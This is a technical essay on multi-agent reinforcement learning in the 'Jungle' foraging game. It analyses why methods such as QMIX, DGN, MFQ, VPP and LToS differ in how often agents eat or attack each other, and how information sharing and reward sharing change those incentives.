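The best outcome is for both agents to choose A, which yields 8. But early in training, the other agent acts more or less at random, so choosing A yields (8 − 12 − 12)/3 ≈ −5.3 on average, while B or C yields −4. Each agent learns that A is the worst choice and stops choosing it, so the other never sees that A can yield 8. A is the better choice only if the other agent picks it more than three-eighths of the time.

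More exploration doesn't solve QMIX's problem in this game. Rashid and colleagues analysed an idealised version that is given the true reward for every pair of choices and fits its monotonic estimate to all nine pairs equally. The best fit values both agents choosing A at −12 instead of 8, because a higher estimate would force larger errors for other pairs. The agents therefore end up with a reward of 0.

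A hunting game in *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) looks more like Jungle. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 by 10 grid. Two agents earn 10 if they try to catch the same prey together, but an agent that tries alone is penalized. With a penalty of 2, an attempt is worthwhile only if a partner joins in more than one-sixth of the time. QMIX, independent Q-learning and a simpler method that adds up the agents' scores all finished with a return of 0, which is what agents get if they never try to catch anything.

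### Does overgeneralisation explain the Jungle result?

Eating in Jungle is less risky for the group than hunting alone is in that game. An agent can eat without a partner, so it only needs the others not to attack. For two agents that can choose to stay away, the common total is as follows:

| | Other eats | Other attacks | Other stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eat** | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Attack** | −1 | −4 | −0.01 |
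| **Stay away** | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |

The monotonic estimate can't represent this table exactly, because eating is better than staying away unless the other agent attacks. But if the other agent chooses at random, eating brings an average total of 0.67, staying away 0.33 and attacking −1.67. Eating still has the highest average, so this small version of Jungle doesn't lead to mutual avoidance.

Neighbours make eating riskier, but less so for the group than for the individual. A hit takes 4 points from the victim but lowers the group's total by only 2. If each of m neighbours hits the eater with probability p, eating adds an average of 1 − 2mp to the total. This stays positive until mp reaches 1/2, twice the threshold for a self-interested agent. Yi and colleagues don't list the exploration rate they used for QMIX, but at a rate of 0.6, eating beside three neighbours adds 0.55. By these figures,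 QMIX agents should have been less inclined to avoid food than DQN agents, yet they earned much less.

Another possible explanation is that agents in Jungle use the same action to eat food and to hurt a neighbour. If agents and food are scattered at random at the start of a game, an attack that hits something hits another agent in 19 of 31 cases and food in the other 12. On average, such a hit changes the group's total reward by (12 − 2 × 19)/31 ≈ −0.84 but gives the attacker (12 + 2 × 19)/31 ≈ 1.6.

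A network that can't yet tell the two targets apart well would therefore learn that attack actions are bad if it is trained on the common total, and good if it is trained on individual rewards. This would explain why QMIX agents stop eating while DQN agents eat and fight. With more training, a network should learn to tell food from agents, but the common total makes this slow because one meal changes it by 1 point while 19 other agents are changing it in the same step. This account fits both explanations Yi and colleagues give, but it is also conjecture.

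The other games in the study suggest that QMIX has trouble with large groups in general. In a two-agent corridor game based on the prisoner's dilemma, it did learn to cooperate, though slowly. In the traffic game, which has 36 agents and no attacks, it kept letting vehicles through in one direction while holding back those in the other. Its near-zero score in Jungle may therefore have little to do with fear of attack itself.

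A researcher could separate these explanations by giving agents one action for eating and another for attacking. If QMIX agents then ate normally, the shared action would be the cause. If they still stayed away, repeating the test with fewer agents on a smaller board would show whether group size matters. Reporting attacks and meals separately would also help, because over 100 steps a score of 0.04 could come from either four meals and no attacks or ten meals and three attacks.

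Several newer methods address overgeneralisation directly. Rashid and colleagues give less weight to errors on poor joint actions, which let their version of QMIX learn a hunting task that the original could not. *Deep Coordination Graphs* adds value estimates for pairs of agents to those for single agents. When every pair was linked, all its training runs solved the hunting game with a penalty of 2. Zhu and colleagues have each agent learn from the best of several possible next situations, as if the other agents will act well. In Jungle, this optimism would be reasonable for agents that all train on the common total, but risky for self-interested agents, whose neighbours gain by attacking.

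*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that QMIX without the monotonic restriction reliably reached the best joint action in small matrix games, as long as agents mostly chose the actions they currently rated highest. When agents explored completely at random, QMIX failed with or without the restriction. The paper's proof covers games with a single state and known rewards. Jungle has many states, and if QMIX explored there at the same rate as the other methods, its agents acted mostly at random early in training.

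## What agents gain by sharing information with neighbours

DGN and MFQ, the two methods that earned the most reward in the first Jungle experiments, change only what each agent knows about the others when it chooses an action, not how it is rewarded. Yet DGN agents attacked each other 1.14 times per game and MFQ agents 2.74 times, compared with 7.35 for ordinary Q-learners. The information might make agents less willing to attack, or it might just help them find food where no other agent is within reach.

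### Averaged messages and averaged actions

In CommNet, each agent's network turns its observation into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and sends it to all the other agents. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the agent then receives the average of the others' messages,

cᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ hⱼ (summed over all agents j other than i),

and feeds it into its next layer. With 20 agents, each message makes up 1/19 of the average, or about 5 per cent. A neighbour that is about to attack counts for no more than an agent on the far side of the board, and the average doesn't reveal who sent what. This probably explains why CommNet did little better than ordinary Q-learning in Jungle.

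Mean-field Q-learning (MFQ) gives an agent the average action of its neighbours, of which there are three in these experiments. The agent's Q-value has the form Q(oᵢ, aᵢ, āᵢ), where āᵢ lists the share of neighbours that took each action. If two of the three attacked the cell to their left and one moved up, āᵢ contains 2/3 for attacking left, 1/3 for moving up and 0 for the other six actions. The neighbours choose at the same time as the agent, so the agent has to use their average action from the previous step.

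In Jungle, an agent's view doesn't include past attacks. The average of its neighbours' actions partly supplies this information, though it contains very little detail. Jiang and colleagues object that averaging removes the differences between neighbours. For example, an agent can learn that one of its three neighbours attacked something, but not which one.

### How DGN works

DGN treats the agents as nodes in a graph and links each one to its three nearest neighbours. The links change as the agents move. At every time step, the network turns observations into Q-values.

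The encoder has two layers, of 512 and 128 units, that turn an agent's view and coordinates into a feature vector hᵢ of 128 numbers. All agents use the same encoder. Jiang and Lu explain that the next stage could hardly learn to relate agents to each other if each encoded its observations differently.

**Attention.** The network multiplies each feature vector by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that agent i gives to agent j is

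αᵢⱼ = exp(τ qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₑ exp(τ qᵢ·kₑ),

where τ is a scaling factor of 0.25 and the sum runs over the agent itself and its three neighbours. The four weights therefore add up to 1. Suppose the products q·k are 4 for the agent itself, 8 for one neighbour and 0 for the other two. The weights are then about 0.22, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.08, so the agent draws mostly on the first neighbour. It adds up the four values, each multiplied by its weight.

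DGN does this eight times in parallel with different matrices, so an agent can attend to different neighbours for different purposes. Another layer then combines the eight results into a new feature vector.

The second layer repeats the attention step on the new vectors. Each neighbour's vector now includes information from its own neighbours, so an agent can use information from up to 13 agents (itself, its three neighbours and their nine neighbours) while exchanging messages with only three.

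The network joins the original feature vector to the outputs of both attention layers and computes a Q-value for each of the eight actions.

Training minimizes the same average squared error as ordinary Q-learning with a shared network, except that agent i's Q-value, Q(Oᵢ, aᵢ), now depends on Oᵢ, the observations of all the agents whose information reaches it. The target,

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ max Q(O′ᵢ, a′),

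still contains only agent i's own reward. When computing it, Jiang and colleagues keep each agent's neighbours the same in both time steps, even if the agents have moved, to make learning more stable.

An optional penalty on abrupt changes of attention adds λ · D(αᵢ ‖ α′ᵢ) to the loss. Here αᵢ and α′ᵢ are the agent's attention weights in the second layer now and one step later, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) and λ is 0.03. If an agent's main attention switches from one neighbour to another, changing the weights from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, the divergence is 0.6 × ln 7 ≈ 1.17. The penalty is then about 0.035, the same as the loss from an error of 0.19 in a Q-value.

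In Battle, the penalty raised the mean reward from 0.84 to 0.91. Agents trained with it were less easily distracted by new arrivals and kept chasing the same enemy. The Jungle table in the 2019 version of the paper covers only DGN without the penalty. Those agents already seldom hurt each other, so the penalty isn't the main reason attacks fell.

### How many neighbours help

Jiang and colleagues also tested DGN in Jungle with one, two, three and four neighbours. Results improved up to three neighbours and worsened at four.

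One possible reason is the layout of the board. An agent beside food has three other adjacent cells, so its three nearest neighbours include every agent that can attack it in the current step. A fourth neighbour can't attack it, and the network has to learn to ignore most of what that neighbour sends. This is conjecture, since the test varied only the number of neighbours, not their distance.

The best number of neighbours depends on the task. In *Intention Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2020) ran similar tests with a different method in a game where 30 agents cooperate to cover landmarks. Eight neighbours worked best, and linking every agent to all the others did worse. Three neighbours picked at random were much less useful than the three nearest, and results also got worse when the list of neighbours was updated only every five or ten steps.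 Information therefore seems to help most when it comes from agents that are nearby at that moment.

### Why attacks become rarer

When two agents stand side by side at their food, attacking earns an agent 1 point more than eating, whatever the other does. Knowing the other's next action doesn't change that, so DGN must reduce attacks in some other way.

Sharing information may help agents predict danger. Suppose a neighbour attacks in half of all encounters and the agent can't tell which half. Eating then brings an average of (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so the agent does better to stay away and get 0. If shared information reveals when the neighbour will attack, the agent can eat when it is safe and stay away otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The agent then stays away less often, but it can also tell which neighbours are safe to attack, and attacking them brings 2 points instead of 1.

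Prediction can deter an agent from attacking only if the agent expects the victim to hit back. DGN might help a little with this, because a neighbour's message reflects what that neighbour sees, such as whether it has food beside it. But what the neighbour sees doesn't include past attacks. MFQ agents get some information about the previous step's attacks, yet they attacked more than twice as often as DGN agents, so better prediction of retaliation is unlikely to be the main reason DGN agents attacked less.

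There is more support for the idea that sharing helps agents allocate food better. If the 12 pieces are scattered at random, an agent in the middle of the board has about a 17 per cent chance of seeing none of them. If its neighbours' views double the area it knows about, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Agents that know where the food is, and which agents are already close to it, should cross paths less often. They should also spend less time away from food, where they can attack without giving up a meal. Attacks would then become rarer even if agents were as ready to attack as before.

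This fits the earlier estimate that most of DGN's extra reward came from extra meals. Jiang and colleagues also observed that DGN agents chose nearby food and divided it sensibly among themselves. Their routing experiment is also consistent with the estimate. The agents there are data packets that cross a network of 20 routers, earning 10 points on arrival and losing 0.2 whenever they try to enter an overloaded link. Packets can get in each other's way but can't attack.

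| Method | Average delay per packet, in steps |
|---|---|
| DGN | 8.1 |
| MFQ | 9.4 |
| CommNet | 18.6 |
| DQN | 46.7 |

The four methods rank in the same order as in Jungle. A simple rule of always taking the shortest path and waiting at full links gave a delay of 8.7. DGN packets beat even this rule because they learned to take different routes when congestion was about to occur. Sharing information helps agents divide a scarce resource, even in a game that doesn't reward attacking.

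Allocation may not fully explain DGN's results. When Jiang and colleagues put 50 agents on the Jungle board, at least two had nowhere to eat and every agent had more targets nearby. DGN agents attacked about as often as before, while agents trained by the other methods attacked more. If DGN only kept agents apart, its agents should have attacked more too.

Sharing information may also make learning steadier. When an ordinary Q-learner is attacked, it lowers its value estimate for the action it was taking, usually eating, which makes attacking look better by comparison. A DGN agent has more information about its neighbour's situation, so it can learn that eating is bad only in some cases.

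Jiang and Lu argue that sharing weights lets DGN avoid non-stationarity, because the whole system can be viewed as a single network that takes in all observations and produces all actions. But the ordinary Q-learners in these experiments also shared their weights, so weight sharing alone can't explain the difference.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by counting the steps in which an agent has a victim within reach. Better allocation should make such steps less common, while better prediction or steadier learning should lower the proportion of them in which the agent attacks.

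### Do gradients make agents consider each other?

In the 2019 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues offered a more ambitious explanation based on gradients, which are used to adjust a network's weights to reduce the loss. In DGN, the gradient from one agent's error passes back through the attention layers to its neighbours' encodings. The researchers concluded that an agent therefore "considers how its policy affects other agents" as well as maximizing its own reward.

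The 2020 version instead describes graph convolution (the attention layers) as optimizing a policy by jointly considering the agents whose information reaches it. It also describes DGN as a way of dividing up a central policy that optimizes the average expected return of all agents.

The gradients do pass between agents, but the training loss doesn't support the conclusion in either version. Suppose a victim expected 25 from eating and its target after an attack is 21. The gradient from this error changes how the attacker's observation is encoded, so that the victim's network can better predict the lost points next time. In effect, the attacker's message becomes a better warning. Once the victim correctly expects 21, the error and its gradient are zero, although the victim still loses 4 points in every attack.

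The attacker chooses its action using its own Q-values, which the loss trains on the attacker's own reward. Because the agents share weights, a correction for the victim can also change the attacker's Q-values, but nothing pushes that change towards restraint. The 2020 description has a similar problem, because averaging the agents' prediction errors is different from maximizing their average return. To maximize the average return, an agent would have to consider how its action affects everyone's reward, whereas a DGN agent picks the action with the highest Q-value for itself. Jiang and Lu describe DGN more precisely in their notes on the code, as optimizing one set of parameters for N objectives, one for each agent.

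The results for CommNet and MFQ are also evidence against the gradient explanation. Gradients pass between agents in CommNet but not in MFQ. If these gradients were the main cause of cooperation, CommNet should have done better than MFQ. Instead, MFQ achieved about 90 per cent of DGN's improvement over ordinary Q-learning, and CommNet about 14 per cent.

A more direct test would train DGN with the same messages but block the gradients between agents. If attacks stayed rare, the information itself would be the cause. If attacks became more common, the gradients would matter, though perhaps only because they make the messages more informative.

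According to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026), most methods use communication to make up for each agent's limited view of the environment and to help agents coordinate. If DGN benefits mainly from the wider view, it should lose its advantage when agents can already see everything.

### The prisoner corridor

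Yi and colleagues tested DGN in such a game, which they call "prisoner". Two agents start on either side of the middle of a corridor and can see all of it. At every step, each agent moves left or right and loses 0.01 points. Goals worth 1 point each are in the middle and at both ends. The middle goal is the closest to both agents, and the game ends as soon as either agent reaches a goal. If both reach the middle together, one of them, chosen at random, gets the point.

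An agent defects by heading for the middle and cooperates by heading for the goal at its own end. The table gives the first agent's expected reward, excluding the penalty for moving.

| | Other goes to the middle | Other goes to its own end |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to the middle** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Go to own end** | 0 | 1 |

If the other agent goes to the middle with probability p, an agent earns p/2 more by going there too, and it avoids the longer walk. Going to the middle, or defecting, is therefore always better for the individual, but if both agents defect, they earn about half of what they could have.

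DGN agents settled on mutual defection, with an average return of about 0.5, like ordinary Q-learners. Yi and colleagues explain that DGN only uses neighbours' observations, which add no new information in this game. LToS, their reward-sharing method, quickly learned to cooperate in the same corridor.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that DGN makes agents take each other's rewards into account. The two agents are linked in the graph, so messages and gradients pass between them, and with only one other agent, any such effect should be easy to see. The result is also what we would expect from the loss.

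But the corridor differs from Jungle in ways that limit the comparison. Almost all of the incentive to defect comes from fear that the other agent will defect. Going to the middle when the other agent cooperates avoids only the penalty for a few steps, while cooperating with a defector loses half a point. The game also ends after one encounter, so agents can't retaliate, and there is no hidden food to find. The result shows that DGN doesn't remove a selfish motive, but it leaves open how far better information can reduce attacks in a larger game where agents often miss food or misjudge danger.

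### Messages about intended actions

Qu and colleagues make a similar criticism of DGN. They write that its agents spread information about what they observe, but that each still learns its policy by independent Q-learning and neglects the others' plans. Vo and Lin likewise object that, in earlier methods that train on neighbourhoods, the agents within a neighbourhood still choose their actions independently.

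Qu and colleagues' own method has agents exchange their plans before they act. They first called it intention propagation and later renamed it variational policy propagation (VPP). In each time step, it works like this:

1. Each agent makes a provisional plan from its own observation. The plan is a list of numbers that represents how likely the agent is to take each action.
2. It sends the plan to its neighbours and receives theirs.
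3. It revises its plan in the light of theirs, using attention to decide how much weight each neighbour gets.
4. The agents repeat the exchange two or three times, then turn their final plans into probabilities and draw their actions.

Agents finish exchanging plans before any of them commits to an action. They also share information about their observations, as in DGN, to make up for their limited views. Qu and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of exchange, the plans approach the best approximation of a joint policy that gives each agent separate action probabilities. The proof assumes that an agent's reward depends only on its own and its neighbours' actions, which is reasonable in Jungle because attacks reach only adjacent cells.

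VPP also has a different goal from DGN. It maximizes the total reward of the group, by training the policy to minimize

J = E[Σ log qᵢ(aᵢ) − Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ, actions of i's neighbours)],

where qᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability that agent i gives to its chosen action. The first sum discourages agents from becoming too predictable too early. The second adds up the Q-values of all agents, and each of these depends on the neighbours' actions as well as the agent's own.

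When neighbouring agents are trained on the sum of their Q-values, the victim's loss affects the attacker's training. If one of two agents eating side by side switches to attacking, its Q-value rises by 1 and its neighbour's falls by 4, counting only immediate rewards. The sum falls by 3, so training makes the attack less likely. In DGN, only the rise of 1 would affect the attacker's estimate.

Qu and colleagues show why plans matter with a small game in which nine agents on a 3 by 3 grid each choose 0 or 1. The group loses a point for every pair of adjacent agents that choose differently. There are 12 such pairs, so agents choosing at random lose an average of 6 points. VPP learned to make all the choices match, while a version without communication kept choosing at random. The agents could also have solved this game without messages by always choosing 0, so the result shows only that plans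 make coordination easier to learn.

VPP changes both the messages and the objective, so its results can't show what exchanging plans would do for self-interested agents. The comparison with QMIX is more informative, since both methods aim to maximize the group's total reward. In Yi and colleagues' Jungle tests, VPP scored 0.63 and QMIX 0.04. The gap could arise because VPP learns a value for each small neighbourhood, while QMIX has to learn one value for the joint action of 20 agents, or because VPP lets agents adjust to each other's plans.

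### Two papers with opposite results

Qu and colleagues report that VPP beats DGN in Jungle. Yi and colleagues found the reverse: VPP scored 0.63 and DGN 0.66. Both tests used 20 agents and 12 pieces of food on a 30 by 30 board, but they probably differed in several other ways.

The studies differ in game length. Qu and colleagues stopped each game after 25 steps because this worked better than 100, and they applied the same limit to every method. Yi and colleagues say they followed the original setting, in which test games last 120 steps. In a 120-step game, their upper bound of 0.95 corresponds to an average walk of six steps to the nearest food. The same walk in a 25-step game would lower the bound to 19/25 = 0.76. The shorter the game, the more an agent's reward depends on reaching food quickly rather than on staying near other agents without fighting.

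The number of neighbours may have differed too. Yi and colleagues used three, which had worked best for DGN, whereas Qu and colleagues usually used four for small groups. Qu and colleagues ran most of their experiments for at least a million steps, while the original Jungle experiments had 2,000 training games, or 240,000 steps if those games were as long as the test games. VPP might need the extra time, since Yi and colleagues note that it can converge slowly.

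VPP may also not have worked as intended in Yi and colleagues' tests. In the corridor, it earned only slightly more than 0.5, even though its objective includes both agents' rewards and the best joint policy is simple. QMIX learned to cooperate there. VPP may be poorly suited to that game, or the version they ran may have needed different settings.

Neither group was neutral. Qu and colleagues were promoting VPP. Yi and colleagues built LToS on top of DGN, and Zongqing Lu co-wrote both the DGN and LToS papers. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend more time making it work, even when they try to be fair. Qu and colleagues list the settings they tuned for every method, which helps, but they show the Jungle results only as learning curves and don't count attacks.

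The small number of training runs also limits what can be concluded from these comparisons. Jiang and colleagues trained each method three times, and the other two groups five times. If two methods are equally good, three runs of each leave a 1 in 20 chance that every run of one particular method will beat every run of the other. With five runs each, the chance is 1 in 252. Small samples can therefore establish a large and consistent difference, such as DGN's 0.66 against ordinary Q-learning's 0.24, at least for the versions and settings tested.

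A difference of 0.03, however, is too small to rule out chance if the standard deviation between runs is more than about 0.024, because the gap between two five-run averages is then less than two standard errors. Yi and colleagues show the spread between runs only as shading around their curves. It is reasonable to conclude that DGN and VPP performed about equally well in Yi and colleagues' tests, and that VPP may do better under Qu and colleagues' conditions. To settle the question, an independent group would need to run each method perhaps 20 times with the same game length and report meals and attacks separately.

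### Later experiments

Results on the original game since 2023 are hard to find. Vo and Lin's 2025 experiment uses the name Jungle but gives no reward for attacking, so it can't show whether information restrains agents that would gain by attacking. It is still another example of better allocation. In their method, Q-MARL, a network recommends actions for all the agents in each neighbourhood, and each agent combines the recommendations from every neighbourhood it belongs to.

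In one example from Vo and Lin, an agent moves away from a piece of food that others have already partly surrounded, even though it can't see the food. One neighbour takes the last free place beside the food and another leaves to search elsewhere. Q-MARL's best version scored 90.94 per cent in this game, compared with 22.66 per cent for a basic policy-gradient method, but Vo and Lin don't explain how these percentages relate to the amount of food eaten.

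## How sharing rewards removes the reason to attack

Even when agents share information, an agent beside food still earns 1 point more by hitting its neighbour than by eating. Reward sharing trains each agent on a mixture of its own reward and the rewards of others, so part of the victim's loss counts against the attack.

### How much concern is enough

Suppose two agents stand side by side, each with food in reach, and each adds w times the other's reward to its own. Attacking instead of eating raises an agent's own reward by g − f and lowers the other's by h. The attack stops paying when

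w > (g − f)/h.

In Jungle, this means w > 1/4 beside food. Away from food, an attacker gives up no meal, so the condition becomes w > g/h = 1/2. In both cases, an agent can care less about its neighbour than about itself and still have no reason to attack. The condition is the same whatever the other agent does, so a large enough w removes both greed and fear as motives for attacking.

Most sharing methods have agents give reward away instead of counting it twice. Let an attacker keep a share s of its own reward, and let the victim pass a share t of its reward to the attacker. The victim passes on losses as well as gains, so the attack costs the attacker 4t, and it stops paying when

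s(g − f) < t · h.

If two agents share only with each other, t = 1 − s, and each must keep less than 80 per cent. If each agent splits what it gives away evenly among three neighbours, t = (1 − s)/3, and each must keep less than 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

| Agents that receive a share | Largest share an agent can keep, beside food | Largest share an agent can keep, away from food |
|---|---|---|
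| 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 57% | 40% |
| 19 | 17% | 10% |

When each agent shares its reward with more agents, less of a victim's loss reaches its attacker, so everyone has to give away more of their reward to remove the reason to attack. Sharing with near neighbours works well in Jungle because any attacker of an agent beside food is one of that agent's three nearest neighbours.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while resolving a dilemma. Willis and colleagues estimated this level for trained agents in two seven-player games. It was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, where agents can overpick apples, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. These levels correspond to a w of about 0.33 to 0.4 in Commons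 Harvest and 0.4 to 0.5 in Clean Up. Jungle's thresholds of 1/4 and 1/2 are similar, so agents there don't need to share unusually generously.

### Guilt over unequal rewards

Agents can also learn to dislike unequal rewards. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model from behavioural economics called inequity aversion, in which an agent's reward becomes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α · (average amount by which others are ahead) − β · (average amount by which i is ahead).

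The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. If one of two agents in Jungle attacks while the other eats, the attacker gets 2 and the victim gets −3, a gap of 5 points. The attack is then worth 2 − 5β to the attacker, which is less than the 1 point for eating if β is above 0.2. Away from food, the gap is 6 points and the threshold for β is 1/3.

Guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt because it removes the incentive to attack a neighbour who eats (greed) but not the incentive to attack one who attacks (fear). If both agents attack, each gets −2, so neither is ahead and neither feels guilty. An agent that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. With β = 0.3 and no envy, eating is the better choice only if the neighbour eats more than two-thirds of the time.

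The threshold also rises with the size of the group, because the formula averages over all the other agents. If five agents are eating and one attacks another, the attacker is 5 points ahead of its victim but only 1 point ahead of each of the other three. Its average lead is 2 points, so β must be above 0.5. With 20 agents, β must be above 0.83.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, in groups of five. This value of β is a tenth of Jungle's one-step threshold for a group that size, but the two numbers measure different things. Their agents compare running totals of recent reward,

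eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

where λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. One unequal step therefore causes guilt for many steps afterwards. If the totals faded by 5 per cent per step, a single lead would count about 20 times over, ignoring discounting and later rewards, and a β of 0.05 would act more like 1. Whether it would deter attacks in Jungle depends on λ and would need a test.

In their version of Clean Up, two of the five guilty agents in each group regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected much more reward than ordinary learners. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt signal, which suggests that guilt helped by warning agents early about long-term damage. Agents in Jungle have less need of such a warning, since the victim loses its 4 points in the same step as the attack.

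*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines concern for others with inequity aversion, a preference for equality. In the same two kinds of game, its agents earned more reward as a group than agents with inequity aversion alone. The combination also makes sense for Jungle, because agents concerned for others would count the damage from a mutual attack, which agents with only inequity aversion ignore.

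### How LToS learns what to share

LToS (short for "learning to share"), the method of Yi and colleagues, lets agents change their shares from step to step. Each agent has a high-level policy that decides how to divide its reward and a low-level policy that decides how to move and attack. In each time step:

1. The high-level policy outputs four shares that add up to 1, one for the agent itself and one for each of its three neighbours.
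2. The agents tell their neighbours what share each will receive.
3. The low-level policy, a DGN network, takes in the observations and the incoming shares and chooses an action.
4. The agents receive their rewards from the game and divide them as announced. DGN then trains on what each agent ends up with.

The two policies learn alternately. To train the high-level policy, each agent estimates how its future reward would change if it received slightly more of a neighbour's reward, and sends that estimate to the neighbour. The neighbour then adjusts its shares to raise the sum of these estimates. In Jungle, the high-level policy was updated only once every 100 games, which gave the low-level policy time to adapt to the current shares.

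Sharing moves reward between agents but never creates or destroys it. If wⱼᵢ is the share of agent j's reward that goes to agent i, agent i trains on Σⱼ wⱼᵢrⱼ. Adding this up over all agents gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼᵢrⱼ = Σⱼ rⱼ Σᵢ wⱼᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ,

because each agent's shares add up to 1. For example, suppose two agents each keep 60 per cent, and one attacks while the other eats. The attacker ends up with 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 and the victim with −0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = −1. The total is −1, the same as without sharing, but the attacker now gets 0 instead of 2 and would have done better by eating.

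The high-level policies can therefore target the group's true total reward by adding up the agents' own value estimates, and they can raise that total only by changing how agents behave. Guilt can change the total even when behavior stays the same, because it subtracts reward that no other agent receives.

### What LToS achieved

Yi and colleagues compared LToS with DGN alone and with a version of LToS whose shares never change. The table also includes two traffic games, set on an artificial street grid and on part of Shenzhen's road network. Higher scores are better in Jungle, and lower scores are better in the traffic games.

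| Method | Jungle, reward per step | Grid traffic, red lights per junction | Shenzhen traffic, red lights per junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.24 | 0.90 | 13.99 |
| DGN | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| DGN with fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

LToS closed about two-thirds of the gap between DGN and the estimated limit in Jungle. Its agents shared food even where pieces lay close together and agents were easy to attack.

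Most of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.86 must come from extra meals. In the original experiments, DGN agents made only 1.14 attacks each per game, which lowered the group's score by about 0.02 points per agent per step. If DGN agents attacked about as often in these tests, removing every attack would have raised their score to only about 0.68, or slightly more if each attack had replaced a meal. The rest of the gain amounts to roughly 20 extra meals per agent in a 120-step game. Agents that no longer expect attacks have less reason to hesitate near food, but Yi and colleagues don't report attacks and meals separately, so better foraging could also have contributed.

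They also varied the number of agents from 10 to 50, with three pieces of food for every five agents.

| Agents | LToS, reward per step | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

LToS beat DGN and fixed shares at every size. It did worst on the emptiest board, probably because food was hard to find. With six pieces of food scattered at random, an agent in the middle of the board has about a 42 per cent chance of seeing none of them at the start, compared with about 1 per cent when there are 30. Crowding alone evidently doesn't stop reward sharing from working, but the amount of food grew with the number of agents in these runs, so they don't test 50 agents with only 12 pieces.

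In the prisoner corridor, where DGN settled on mutual defection, LToS quickly reached nearly the highest possible return. One agent began by giving all its reward to the other, which kept both from racing to the middle. Fixed shares of one half also led to cooperation, but slowly. If the other agent is heading for the middle, racing it there gives each an expected 0.5 points, while yielding gives the other agent the full point. Ignoring the cost of moving, an agent that keeps exactly half gets 0.5 either way, so it has no clear reason to yield, while an agent that keeps less than half does.

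### Why fixed shares helped so little

In the fixed version for Jungle, each agent kept 50 per cent of its reward and gave one-sixth to each of three neighbours. Yi and colleagues tried several settings and kept the best one. By the one-step calculation, this setting should deter attacks beside food, since 0.5 × 1 is less than 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Yet it scored only 0.05 more than DGN, a difference they treat as no gain.

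Their explanation is that fixed shares can't adapt as agents move and their neighbours change. This is plausible for longer-term effects. An agent receives part of its neighbours' future meals, so it can raise its training reward by moving close to well-fed agents without helping them. But the immediate penalty for an attack doesn't depend on stable neighbours, because the attacker and victim are next to each other when the attack happens.

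The traffic results also suggest that changing neighbours are not the whole explanation. Junctions always have the same neighbours, but fixed shares still did slightly worse than DGN on the grid and only slightly better in Shenzhen. The amount of traffic does change, and the learned policies kept less of their own reward at peak times, when junctions had more need to cooperate.

The thresholds suggest another reason. Away from food, an agent that keeps 50 per cent of its own reward has a reason not to attack only if it receives more than a quarter of its victim's reward, and it receives a sixth. Attacking a passer-by still adds 0.5 × 2 − 4/6 ≈ 0.33 to its training reward. Fixed shares at this level therefore protect agents that are eating next to each other but not agents on their way to food.

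Keeping less than 40 per cent would remove that temptation, but it would also make learning noisier. With the 50 per cent setting, an agent gets 0.5 for its own meal and loses 0.67 whenever anyone attacks one of its neighbours. Even if the agent had nothing to do with the attack, the loss counts against whatever it was doing at the time. This is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which action produced which reward. If the agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, cutting the share kept from 50 to 40 per cent makes the noise from neighbours 50 per cent larger relative to the agent's own reward.

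Learned shares could avoid this trade-off by letting an agent keep half its reward and pass the other half to the only neighbour close enough to attack it. An attacker that keeps a share s of its own reward would then gain 2s and lose 2, so attacking anywhere on the board would leave it worse off unless it kept its whole reward. Yi and colleagues show the learned shares only for traffic, so whether LToS does this in Jungle is conjecture.

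An experiment could help separate these explanations. Each agent could keep a fixed 60 per cent of its reward and give the rest to its nearest neighbour. This would deter that neighbour from attacking, both beside food and away from it. If the score came close to 0.86, the main problem was sharing with too many agents. If it stayed near 0.71, agents probably need to adjust their shares as circumstances change.

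Sharing rewards in the right proportions isn't enough, however. NeurComm weighted an agent's own reward and its neighbours' in the same ratio as the fixed version of LToS, yet its agents mostly stayed away from food. The two methods differ in how agents exchange information, so sharing seems to work in Jungle only if agents can also make sense of what is happening around them.

### Sharing in other dilemmas

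In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested reward sharing in nine grid-world settings. They varied w, the weight an agent gives to another agent's reward compared with its own, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (a common reward for the whole group). The table shows the average return in five of these settings.

| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
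| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

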